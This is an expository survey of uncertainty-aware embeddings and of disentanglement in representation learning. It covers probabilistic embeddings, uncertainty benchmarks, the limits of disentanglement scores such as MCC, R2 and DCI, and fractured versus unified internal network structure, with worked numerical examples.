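Suppose a picture shows a two-digit number. The second digit is clearly a 7, but something covers most of the first, which could be a 1 or a 4. An ordinary encoder still maps the picture to a single point. A point in the cluster for 17 is wrong if the number is 47, and vice versa. A point halfway between may be close to neither, or may land in the cluster for some other number. Nothing in the vector shows that the picture was hard to read, so later steps can't account for it. Oh and colleagues (2018) used this example in *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* to argue that an embedding should cover a region instead of a point.

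### Ambiguity, unfamiliarity and the classifier's confidence

The covered digit is a case of ambiguity, also called aleatoric uncertainty. The picture lacks the necessary information, so more training won't help. Unfamiliarity, or epistemic uncertainty, arises when an input differs from the training data, and more examples can reduce it. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with image search. The query "a pet" is ambiguous because it fits several photographs. A clear sketch of a cat is unfamiliar to a model that never trained on sketches.

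A classifier's confidence applies to a fixed list of answers, which someone searching for new kinds of object doesn't have. The embedding can also make the output look more certain than it should. A common way to test the uncertainty of models that answer questions about images is to generate several answers and measure how much they differ. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that overconfident image embeddings make the answers too similar, so the test underestimates uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) uses both ambiguity in the embeddings and variety in the answers to predict whether an answer is correct.

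### Giving an embedding a spread

Oh and colleagues trained a network to output a mean and a spread for each coordinate, which together define a normal distribution:

$$p(z \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\, \text{diag}(\sigma^2(x))\big)$$

A clear 17 should get a narrow distribution, and the half-covered number a wide one. To compare two pictures, the method draws eight points from each and averages the probability of a match over all 64 pairs of points. For one pair, this probability is

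$$p(\text{match} \mid z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,a\|z_1 - z_2\| - b}}$$

where training sets $a$ and $b$. The loss rewards high probabilities for pictures of the same number and low ones for different numbers.

One measure of a picture's uncertainty is the probability that two points drawn from its distribution don't match. Suppose half the points for the covered number fall in the cluster for 17 and half in the cluster for 47. (This requires a mixture of two normal distributions, which Oh and colleagues also tried.) If two points match only when they are in the same cluster, the uncertainty is 0.5, compared with close to 0 for a clear picture.

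With two-dimensional embeddings, a vote among the five nearest neighbours identified 76.0% of partly covered numbers, against 58.3% with ordinary point embeddings. On clear pictures, the gain was under one percentage point. Oh and colleagues used very few dimensions because all methods did almost perfectly with more, so the large gain may not carry over to embeddings of normal size. Their uncertainty measure was also worse at detecting new classes than covered digits.

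A distribution's spread can shrink until the embedding is effectively a point again. Oh and colleagues guarded against this with a small penalty that pulls each distribution towards a standard normal one. Without the penalty, the correlation between certainty and accuracy on clear three-digit numbers fell from 0.69 to −0.08. In *Confidence Optimization for Probabilistic Encoding*, Xia, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem in text classification. They called it variance collapse and tried rewarding larger spreads directly.

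These embeddings also have only one uncertainty value for the whole input, as *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out. That paper's model predicts hidden parts of an image and gives each position its own uncertainty. But that uncertainty reflects how hard the hidden part is to guess, so it can be high even when the visible part is perfectly clear.

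### Computing similarity between distributions

Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Probabilistic Embeddings Revisited*, compare three ways of scoring two distributions. One can compare only the means, average the distance between sampled points, or calculate how much the distributions overlap. The overlap is called the mutual likelihood score:

$$\int p(z \mid x_1)\, p(z \mid x_2)\, dz$$

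The overlap between two normal distributions has an exact formula. In one dimension, if both spreads are 0.5, the overlap is 0.56 when the means coincide and 0.01 when they are 2 apart. If both spreads are 1, the overlaps are 0.28 and 0.10. Blurred pictures, which have wider spreads, therefore never match strongly, but the distance between their means also matters less.

Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for two identical distributions, however wide they are. This is a drawback when judging whether two pictures show the same number, since a picture of a 17 and a picture of a 47 could both produce the same 17-or-47 distribution.

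In most of Karpukhin and colleagues' comparisons, using only the means worked as well as the other methods or slightly better. The spread seems more useful as a separate warning than as part of the similarity score.

### Vector length and error-predicting heads

Some face recognition methods use the length of an image's vector, before it is scaled to length 1, as a sign of image quality. This may work because image networks tend to place inputs with few recognisable features close to the origin. When Karpukhin and colleagues cropped bird photographs by random amounts, vector length correlated with how much of the picture remained at 0.54, compared with only 0.06 for the classifier's highest class probability.

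However, ordinary training doesn't require a representation's length to indicate confidence. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, warns that other effects of training could influence the length, and cites a suspicion that it is merely a by-product of training classifiers.

A more direct design adds a small network, called a head, that takes the embedding and predicts the main model's loss on that input. If the loss is 2.0 and the head predicts 0.5, the head's penalty is (2.0 − 0.5)² = 2.25. Kirchhof found that training the head and the encoder together made both worse, because their training objectives pulled the encoder's weights in different directions. The solution was to stop the head's training signal from reaching the encoder, which leaves the embeddings unchanged and lets the head train on stored copies of them. For one large model, training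 the head this way took under two and a half hours on a single graphics processor, instead of 18 days.

The head's uncertainty rose when Kirchhof blurred or cropped images, and it was higher for images that people disagreed about. But its values on unfamiliar datasets had the same distribution as on the training data. The head appears to measure only ambiguity, so it can't detect unfamiliar inputs.

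### The URL benchmark

*URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such signals predict retrieval errors on new classes. The tester embeds labelled images of classes that weren't in the training data and records an uncertainty for each. An embedding counts as correct if its nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct embedding in which the wrong one has the higher uncertainty.

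Suppose three correct items have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.2 and 0.9. Pairing each wrong item with each correct one gives six pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the wrong item has the higher uncertainty. The wrong item at 0.9 is above all three correct ones, while the one at 0.2 is above only the item at 0.1. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random uncertainties would score 0.5 on average.

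The AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it. Kirchhof and colleagues chose a ranking because nobody can turn an uncertainty into a probability of error before knowing the task. A ranking also helps detect when a method gives every item the average error rate, because such a method would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, even though its probabilities would be right on average.

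Eleven methods were trained on ImageNet and tested on birds, cars and online products. The best scores were 0.569, for a version of InfoNCE that samples from distributions, and 0.568, for a loss-predicting head. A network trained on the test classes scored 0.68. The best transferable signals of 2023 therefore ranked a wrong item as more uncertain than a correct one only about 57% of the time. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since a clear picture can have a wrong neighbour if the encoder misplaced that neighbour.

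Most models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet, but those scores barely predicted performance on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to give higher uncertainty to images that people disagreed about. A method could detect unfamiliar data and still rank errors poorly. Vector length, for example, separated ImageNet pictures from the new datasets with an AUROC of 0.73 but was poor at ranking errors within those datasets. Kirchhof's later head, trained without changing the encoder, beat the earlier methods on this benchmark.

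### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work often adds uncertainty estimates to an existing encoder. For text, *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) estimates uncertainty in an encoder's weights after training. On a yes-or-no task built from search data, this reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.063 to 0.036 for the E5 encoder. It fell from 0.067 to 0.042 for BGE and from 0.077 to 0.043 for GTE.

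For images and text, Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler (2025), in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models*, compared their method, GroVE, with a simple baseline that treats a large cosine distance between an image and a text as uncertainty. They grouped queries by uncertainty and checked whether accuracy fell steadily from group to group. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means there was no useful trend. These are the results for finding captions with CLIP:

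| Uncertainty signal | Flickr30k | COCO | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GroVE | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Flickr30k and COCO show everyday scenes, which are common in CLIP's training data. The baseline was useful on these scenes but failed on fine distinctions between species. GroVE did not always outperform cosine distance. With another encoder, BLIP, it scored 0.22 on COCO in one search direction, compared with 0.80.

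Nautiyal and colleagues measure ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. They first model how image and text embeddings occur together. The ambiguity of a text is then

$$-D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\text{image} \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, p(\text{image})\big)$$

which is 0 if the text doesn't narrow down the images at all, and more negative the more it does. Take the eight objects used earlier, with one equally likely picture of each. "An object" fits all eight and scores 0 bits, "an animal" fits four and scores −1, and "a small land animal" fits only the mouse and scores −3. Unfamiliarity is high when an image and its predicted class rarely occur together in the reference data. Since these data need not resemble the encoder's own training data, the score can flag images that the encoder handles well.

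One paper compared ambiguity scores across four datasets, two encoders and both search directions. Its own score was the only one for which accuracy fell as uncertainty rose in all 16 cases. Its unfamiliarity score was better than an earlier method at identifying which classifications to trust in all ten comparisons.

Other models train with distributions from the start. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) introduced ProLIP, which has a special token for estimating uncertainty. According to *LongProLIP* (2025), ProLIP was the first such model trained on more than a billion image–text pairs. In video search, *Distribution-Alignment Bridge for Uncertainty-Aware Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2026) measures confidence by the gap between the best candidate and its competitors. Accepting only the queries with the largest gaps gave far fewer errors than accepting queries at random, which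 is an easy baseline to beat.

### Signals that detect damage but miss errors

A confidence signal can detect bad pictures without predicting which searches will fail. In Karpukhin and colleagues' tests, confidence had a correlation of up to 0.72 with how much of a cropped image remained. They then used confidence to predict whether the nearest neighbour would be correct, choosing the most favourable threshold. With one method, PFE, the prediction was right for 63.6% of bird photographs, compared with 60.8% for always predicting "correct". For cars, PFE was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for always predicting "correct".

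With Oh and colleagues' method, the prediction was right for 60.2% of cars. Only 39.6% of the neighbours were correct, so always predicting "wrong" would have scored 60.4%, and the confidence added nothing. The URL results show the same gap between detecting damage and predicting errors. One method gave the cropped version of a picture a higher uncertainty than the original 99% of the time, even on new datasets, but no method's AUROC for errors exceeded 0.57.

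Adding uncertainty estimates can also harm the embedding. Kirchhof and colleagues tested each method on two types of network, and in 15 of the 22 combinations, settings that improved the uncertainty estimates tended to reduce retrieval accuracy. In one case, AUROC rose by 0.01 while accuracy fell by 21 percentage points. But a head that doesn't change the encoder doesn't reduce accuracy, and some probabilistic methods in Karpukhin and colleagues' study improved retrieval on datasets with thousands of classes.

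### Similarity thresholds that don't transfer

Many systems, such as FaceNet, accept a match if the distance between two representations is below a threshold. Suppose two photographs of the same coat are 0.6 apart and photographs of different coats are 0.9 apart, while for T-shirts these distances are 0.2 and 0.5. Nearest-neighbour search works for both. But no single threshold does, because any threshold high enough to accept two photographs of the same coat also accepts photographs of different T-shirts.

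Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, use the Operating-Point-Inconsistency Score to measure how much a threshold's performance varies between classes. For each class and threshold, $U$ is the harmonic mean of the share of true matches accepted and the share of false matches rejected. The score is the average squared difference between each class's $U$ and the overall $U$, across the thresholds a user might choose. Among less accurate models, higher accuracy went with more consistent performance across classes, but among the most accurate models it went with less consistent performance.

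An extra loss that penalises same-class pairs whose cosine similarity is too low and different-class pairs whose similarity is too high reduced the inconsistency by up to 55%. Adjusting the threshold after training is simpler, but it needs labelled pairs that resemble the data in use. A single adjustment also can't fix differences between groups of users, so a shop would need to check coats and T-shirts separately.

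### What to do with an uncertain embedding

The simplest response to high uncertainty is to abstain. In the AUROC example, three of the five results are correct. Abstaining on results with uncertainty above 0.5 leaves four, three of them correct, which raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. Removing the remaining error, at 0.2, would also remove the correct results at 0.3 and 0.4. Users should plot this trade-off on labelled examples from their own data and include cosine distance and vector length as baselines, since a more elaborate signal may not beat them.

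If the input is ambiguous, the user can ask for a clearer photograph or a more specific query, or show several candidates. When several pictures show the same object, the user can average their embeddings, weighting each by one over its variance. For example, a coordinate of 0 with variance 1 and a coordinate of 3 with variance 2 have a weighted average of 1, compared with an unweighted average of 1.5.

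If the input is unfamiliar, labelling more examples is a better response. Venkataramanan and colleagues repeatedly selected the 500 most uncertain bird examples to train CLIP further, which improved retrieval more than selecting examples at random. If a signal measures only ambiguity, as Kirchhof's head does, the user needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, because low uncertainty doesn't show that the encoder has seen anything similar.

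## Testing whether each coordinate follows one factor

Rotating the toy vectors by 45 degrees mixed kind with size in both coordinates, so the coordinates were no longer disentangled. When each coordinate follows one factor, people can change one property at a time or discard an irrelevant one, such as lighting. Testing for this requires a list of the true factors, which people rarely have for real data.

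### What counts as recovering the factors

The usual theory assumes that some process $g$ turns a list of factors $s$ into the input, $x = g(s)$, and that the encoder turns the input into $z = f(x)$. Together they give $z = h(s)$. An encoder identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if $h$ belongs to that class, and identifiability is a guarantee that training leads to such an encoder. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, illustrate the three usual classes with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$:

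- **Reordering and rescaling.** Each coordinate is a multiple of one factor, as in $(3V, -R, 2T, 0.5I)$.
- **Elementwise nonlinear change.** Each coordinate is a smooth, invertible function of one factor, such as $R^3$ in place of $R$.
- **Any invertible affine map.** Each coordinate can be a weighted sum of all the factors plus a constant, $z = As + b$, provided that the original factors can be worked out from the result.

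Reordering, rescaling and elementwise changes keep a representation disentangled. An affine map may not, as the 45-degree rotation shows.

### The β-VAE

The classic attempt to learn disentangled representations without labels is the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder outputs a normal distribution for each coordinate and the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw. Training maximises the average over inputs of

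$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other penalizes the encoder for moving its distribution $q(z|x)$ away from a standard normal one, $p(z)$. A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input adds no penalty and carries no information. A coordinate with mean 1 and variance 0.1 adds a penalty of 1.2 if $\beta$ is 1, or 4.8 if $\beta$ is 4, so using it improves the objective only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that.

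On average, the penalty equals the mutual information between input and representation plus the distance between the overall distribution of $z$ and the standard normal. Setting $\beta$ above 1 therefore pushes the encoder to keep less information about the input and to make its coordinates independent. The hope is that these coordinates will be the true factors.

A standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating all the encoder's distributions together doesn't change the penalty. Any preference for particular coordinates must come from something else, such as the rule that the encoder gives each coordinate its own spread.

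### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem goes well beyond rotations. Two or more independent, continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged.

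Suppose pictures vary in size and brightness, which are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. One picture has size 0.84 and brightness 0.5. The proof scrambles these values as follows:

1. Convert each value to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it. This gives (1, 0).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71).
3. Convert back to values between 0 and 1, which gives (0.76, 0.76).

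If the brightness rises to 0.84 and the size stays the same, the scrambled values become (0.50, 0.92), so both have changed. Yet across all pictures the scrambled values are also independent and evenly spread, because rotating independent standard normal values produces independent standard normal values. (Rotating the original values directly would have turned their square into a diamond, which someone could detect.)

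The same pictures could therefore have come from a process whose real factors were the scrambled ones. An algorithm that receives only pictures can't determine which set of factors is real, and a representation that is disentangled under one set is mixed under the other. A method therefore needs assumptions that make it prefer one solution, and the data must fit those assumptions. Locatello and colleagues don't conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice.

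"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested whether existing methods already had suitable assumptions by training more than 12,000 models. These combined six methods, including the β-VAE, with six penalty strengths, seven datasets of simple images and 50 random seeds. The study then used the known factors to measure disentanglement in six ways. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a run with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

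Reconstruction error and other label-free measures had no consistent relationship with disentanglement, so people could not rely on them to recognise a good run. Good settings did not transfer well either. Settings chosen with one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

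As intended, random draws from the encoder's distributions generally became less correlated across coordinates as the penalty grew. But people normally use the mean of each distribution as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer study, reached the same conclusions with over 14,000 models and eight datasets, including one of real photographs of a robot arm.

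### What extra information can do

Two pictures known to differ in only one factor can reveal the scrambling in the example above. If only the brightness differs, both scrambled coordinates change, but only one true coordinate does. Interventions, in which someone changes a chosen factor, supply such pairs. Labels for some of the pictures help more directly, by showing which factor each coordinate should follow.

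*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) lists other sources of information that researchers have used, including the order of events, several views of the same scene, and side information about each example. Another approach is to restrict the process that produces the data. The paper defines factors by how they act on the input, regardless of how the factors are distributed, so its results also cover correlated factors.

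The strictest condition is that no two factors affect the same pixel. If a picture shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, moving the dog changes one set of pixels and moving the cat changes another. If no factor can be split further in the same way, a model that reproduces the data and whose parts also act on separate pixels must recover the true factors, up to reordering and invertible changes within each. The condition can't separate the dog's size from its colour, since both affect the same pixels. A looser version allows overlaps such as shadows, provided that neither factor's pixels include all of the other's, but it requires further assumptions.

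### Three scores

When researchers know the factors, they usually summarise disentanglement in a single number from 0 to 1. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used DCI.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the absolute correlation between every factor and every coordinate. It pairs factors with coordinates one to one to maximize the total, then averages over the pairs. A version based on rank correlation also allows for nonlinear changes to individual coordinates.

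$R^2$ is the share of a factor's variance that a probe can predict from the whole representation, averaged over factors. With a linear probe, it tests whether the representation recovers the factors up to an affine map.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, though people often report only the disentanglement part, which is what "DCI" means below. The tester trains a probe to predict each factor and records how much the probe relies on each coordinate. For coordinate $i$, let $p_i$ be the way its importance divides among the $d$ factors. Its score is

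$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(p_i)}{\log d}$$

where $H$ is entropy. This is 1 if the coordinate helps predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The final score averages over coordinates, giving more weight to those with more total importance.

These are the scores for three encoders of the four toy objects, whose factors are kind and size:

| Encoder output | MCC | $R^2$ | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
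| Size and kind, in that order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both factors, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Kind only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A linear probe can undo the rotation, so $R^2$ can't detect it. MCC and DCI don't show that the last encoder retains no information about size.

### How the scores fail

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders that they wrote as formulas instead of training, so they always knew the right answer. That answer can be less obvious than it looks. In the circuit, the four factors have only two degrees of freedom, because temperature and current determine resistance and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, $R = R_0(1 + \alpha(T - T_0))$, and voltage is current times resistance, $V = IR$. For example, if the resistor has 100 ohms at 20 °C and $\alpha$ is 0.004 per °C, then at 45 °C it has 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes requires 22 volts.

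Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage depends on current and resistance, so an encoder that outputs only temperature and current has lost nothing, while one that outputs only temperature has lost the current. MCC is 1 for both, because it is calculated only from the factors paired with a coordinate. $R^2$ and DCI detected that a factor was redundant when it depended on one other factor, as resistance does, but no score detected this when the factor depended on two others jointly, as voltage does. A probe that could learn to multiply ought to predict voltage, so this may partly be a limit of the probes used.

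A representation can get a perfect DCI score even when it is missing nine of ten independent factors. No coordinate helps predict a missing factor, so that factor has no importance and drops out of the weighted average. Joshi and colleagues prove this for unlimited data. In one of their experiments with 1,000 samples, DCI fell as they removed factors, presumably because the probe assigned some importance to useless coordinates by chance. DCI can also be too low for a perfect encoder. If one coordinate follows temperature and another follows resistance, a flexible probe can predict either factor from either coordinate, so the score drops below 1.

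Correlated factors cause a different error. Suppose a thermostat makes temperature and current rise and fall together, with correlation $\rho$, and an encoder outputs $T + 0.5I$ and $0.5T + I$, with both factors scaled to variance 1. Its MCC is

$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

This score is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8. Even an encoder that outputs $T + I$ twice, and so can't separate the factors, goes from 0.71 to 0.95. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations, MCC for entangled encoders rose as high as 0.97. DCI had the opposite problem. It fell close to 0 with even moderate mixing, so it hardly distinguished a mixed encoder from a useless one. An entangled encoder may work well while the thermostat is running, but its coordinates would become misleading if someone turned the thermostat off.

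Scores are also unreliable when there are more coordinates than factors, as with the sparse features extracted from language models. DCI for a linear mixture rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were just as mixed. MCC was too low for encoders that spread one factor over several coordinates, as when an angle is encoded as its sine and cosine. It was about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and 0.65 with ten, even though the factors were fully recoverable.

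### High scores for random numbers

MCC can be high for a representation that has nothing to do with the input. With $n$ samples, the correlation between a factor and a random coordinate typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. MCC picks the best match for each factor, and among $m$ random coordinates the largest correlation is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

With 1,000 coordinates and 100 samples, this is $\sqrt{2 \times 6.91 / 100}$, or about 0.37.

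Joshi and colleagues' formula implies that this effect depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of coordinates. It predicts an MCC of 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples but only 0.05 for 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, although the ratio $m/n$ is 0.5 in both cases. This conflicts with their claim that the ratio governs the effect and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio is above about 0.1. The formula's prediction can also be too low for small samples. They measured an MCC of 0.83 for random codes in a case where it predicts 0.48.

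They say in summary that all scores rise for random codes, but in their detailed results DCI rose only moderately, and $R^2$ stayed near zero because it is computed on examples the probe didn't train on. The safest check is to score random vectors with the same number of coordinates, samples and factors, and report that score beside the learned representation's score.

All three scores are reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many coordinates as factors. When the factors are correlated, Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$. It is a good test of whether the factors can be recovered, but it can't show whether each has its own coordinate. When there are more coordinates than factors, they trust no single score and recommend comparing several.

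### Getting the same answer and getting the right one

Most real datasets have no list of true factors, but researchers can still train a model twice and compare the results. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two guarantees that earlier work had often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs produce the same representation, up to a simple transformation and a small error. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the factors behind the data. If every run produced the rotated toy vectors, the representation would be statistically identifiable up to reordering and changes of sign, but its coordinates would still not match the factors.

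Nelson and colleagues prove that if training determines a network's outputs, it also nearly determines the representation at an inner layer, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. The error depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. They apply independent component analysis (ICA) after training to remove the remaining rotation.

ICA first "whitens" the data, transforming the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then looks for the rotation that makes each coordinate's distribution as unlike a normal curve as possible. This works because a mixture of independent quantities tends to look more normal than the quantities themselves. In the toy example, each original coordinate is 1 or −1, so the average of its fourth power is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the average is 2, which is closer to the normal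 curve's 3. Rotating until the average is as far from 3 as possible recovers kind and size, but not their order or signs. If the factors were themselves normally distributed, the coordinates would be equally normal after every rotation, and ICA would fail.

Removing a rotation recovers the true factors only if the autoencoder has done no more than rotate them. Nelson and colleagues therefore assume that the factors are independent, that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly, and that both the decoder and the process behind the data roughly preserve distances. These assumptions rule out most of the scrambled alternatives in the impossibility theorem. Sliding a white square across a black picture fits the distance assumption, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. Enlarging the square fits less well, because a larger square gains more pixels per step. Nelson and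 colleagues acknowledge that the distance assumption is hard to check on real networks.

In their tests on pairs of separately trained models, ICA left much of the ambiguity unresolved. They compared it with the best possible rotation, which they found by matching the two models' vectors directly. ICA achieved 59% of that rotation's improvement for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, but only 25% for two runs of the language model Pythia-160M.

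On four image datasets, Nelson and colleagues measured modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor. An ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA averaged 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder alone. On the one dataset of real photographs, these scores were 0.44, 0.45 and 0.42, so ICA made little difference. They used labels to choose among trained models, so the comparison doesn't show how to recognise a good run without labels.

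### Whether later tasks benefit

People have long expected disentangled representations to help models learn later tasks from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors, then dividing the classifiers' accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. As they point out, this is weak evidence against the general idea because few of their models were well disentangled and they tried only one kind of task.

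Nelson and colleagues found that ICA helped on a practical problem. They used embeddings from a large masked autoencoder, trained on microscope images of cells, to classify whether a particular gene had been altered. This is difficult because images also vary with the laboratory plate they came from. On plates that the classifier hadn't trained on, ICA gave the best results for all six genes. For the gene MTOR, the AUROC was 0.663 with the original embedding, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation after whitening reduced it to 0.679. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so depend on how the coordinates are oriented. An ordinary linear readout would probably gain nothing from ICA's rotation.

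Another hoped-for benefit of disentanglement is compositional generalisation, such as recognising a red elephant after seeing only red trucks and grey elephants. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the link as unclear and cites work in which highly disentangled models failed on new combinations when the factors interacted. But *FlowComposer* (2026) reports that removing a component that separates attributes from objects lowered scores on every dataset tested, even though the separation was far from complete and the component seemed to discard useful cues on some datasets.

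These findings are compatible if separation is necessary for handling new combinations but not sufficient. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that any model that handles unseen combinations perfectly must represent each input as a sum of separate parts, one per concept, at right angles to each other. Rotating the whole space keeps the parts separate and at right angles, so a model can meet this requirement without giving each concept its own coordinate.

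### Who chooses the factors

Every score in this section compares a representation with a list of factors that somebody chose. For most benchmarks, these are the settings of the program that drew the pictures. A different program could draw the same pictures from different settings, for example by specifying colours as hue, saturation and brightness instead of amounts of red, green and blue. An encoder with one coordinate each for red, green and blue would then count as entangled instead of disentangled, even though its output had not changed.

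In the circuit, a coordinate that follows voltage is correct even though current and resistance determine voltage. Joshi and colleagues consider it valid to list either all four quantities or only temperature and current, and say the choice depends on the task. An engineer checking whether a component will overheat may want a separate coordinate for voltage, while someone compressing sensor records would find it redundant.

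## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

Judging a representation by the network's performance doesn't require a list of true factors, but it assumes that good answers imply a good representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption representational optimism and challenges it with two small networks that output the same image of a skull but compute it in very different ways.

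### Two networks that draw one skull

Each network in the experiment draws a single picture. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the pixel's distance from the centre. Its outputs are that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows everything the network does.

Each hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so people can view its activations as a picture. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

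The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors saw 15 pictures and picked one or more. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the networks that generated the chosen pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections, to produce the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody set a target. The skull's ancestors developed left–right symmetry and then a rough face long before they looked like a skull.

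Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train another network to copy the skull:

1. They rewrote the evolved network, whose connections skipped between layers, as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation.
2. They kept this design but replaced the weights with random ones.
3. They trained the network for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in a 256-by-256 version of the skull.

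They needed the layered design because gradient descent failed on the original wiring in all three attempts. The copy looked identical to the original.

The two networks' hidden neurons look very different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's neurons produce irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer.

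Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps broke the symmetry and distorted the skull. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while weights that resized the apple in the trained network also altered its stem.

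### Fractured and entangled, unified and factored

A simpler drawing shows how this can happen. Suppose $g(u)$ is bright when $u$ is near 0, and exactly 0 when $u$ is more than 0.2 away from it. These two formulas put identical eyes at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$:

$$g(|x| - 0.5) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x - 0.5) + g(x + 0.5)$$

Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the formula with $|x|$ moves both eyes outwards. In the other formula each eye has its own 0.5, so changing one of them makes the face lopsided.

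A representation is fractured if disconnected parts of the network implement one concept, as with the separate eyes. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, like the apple's size and its stem. Ideally, a representation is unified, meaning the network reuses one mechanism for each concept wherever it applies, and factored, meaning the network keeps separate concepts apart. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce fractured and entangled representations.

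These terms describe how the whole network builds its output, while disentanglement scores apply to the coordinates of one layer. Kumar and colleagues therefore change weights instead of coordinates.

### From the skull to the claims of harm

The two skull networks produce the same value at every pixel, so no test of their outputs could reveal that their internal structures differ. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still give different results when someone intervenes.

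Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fractured, entangled structure harms large models. Such a model might fail to generalise where data are scarce, because it has tied a general rule to particular contexts. It might be less creative, because inventing a new kind of face requires knowing what faces have in common. It might also learn less efficiently over time. If it had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, improving one wouldn't improve the other.

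The sweeps give some support to the point about creativity, since small changes to the evolved skull produce other plausible skulls. But Kumar and colleagues didn't test either network on held-out data or train it on another task, so the skull is not direct evidence about generalisation or continual learning.

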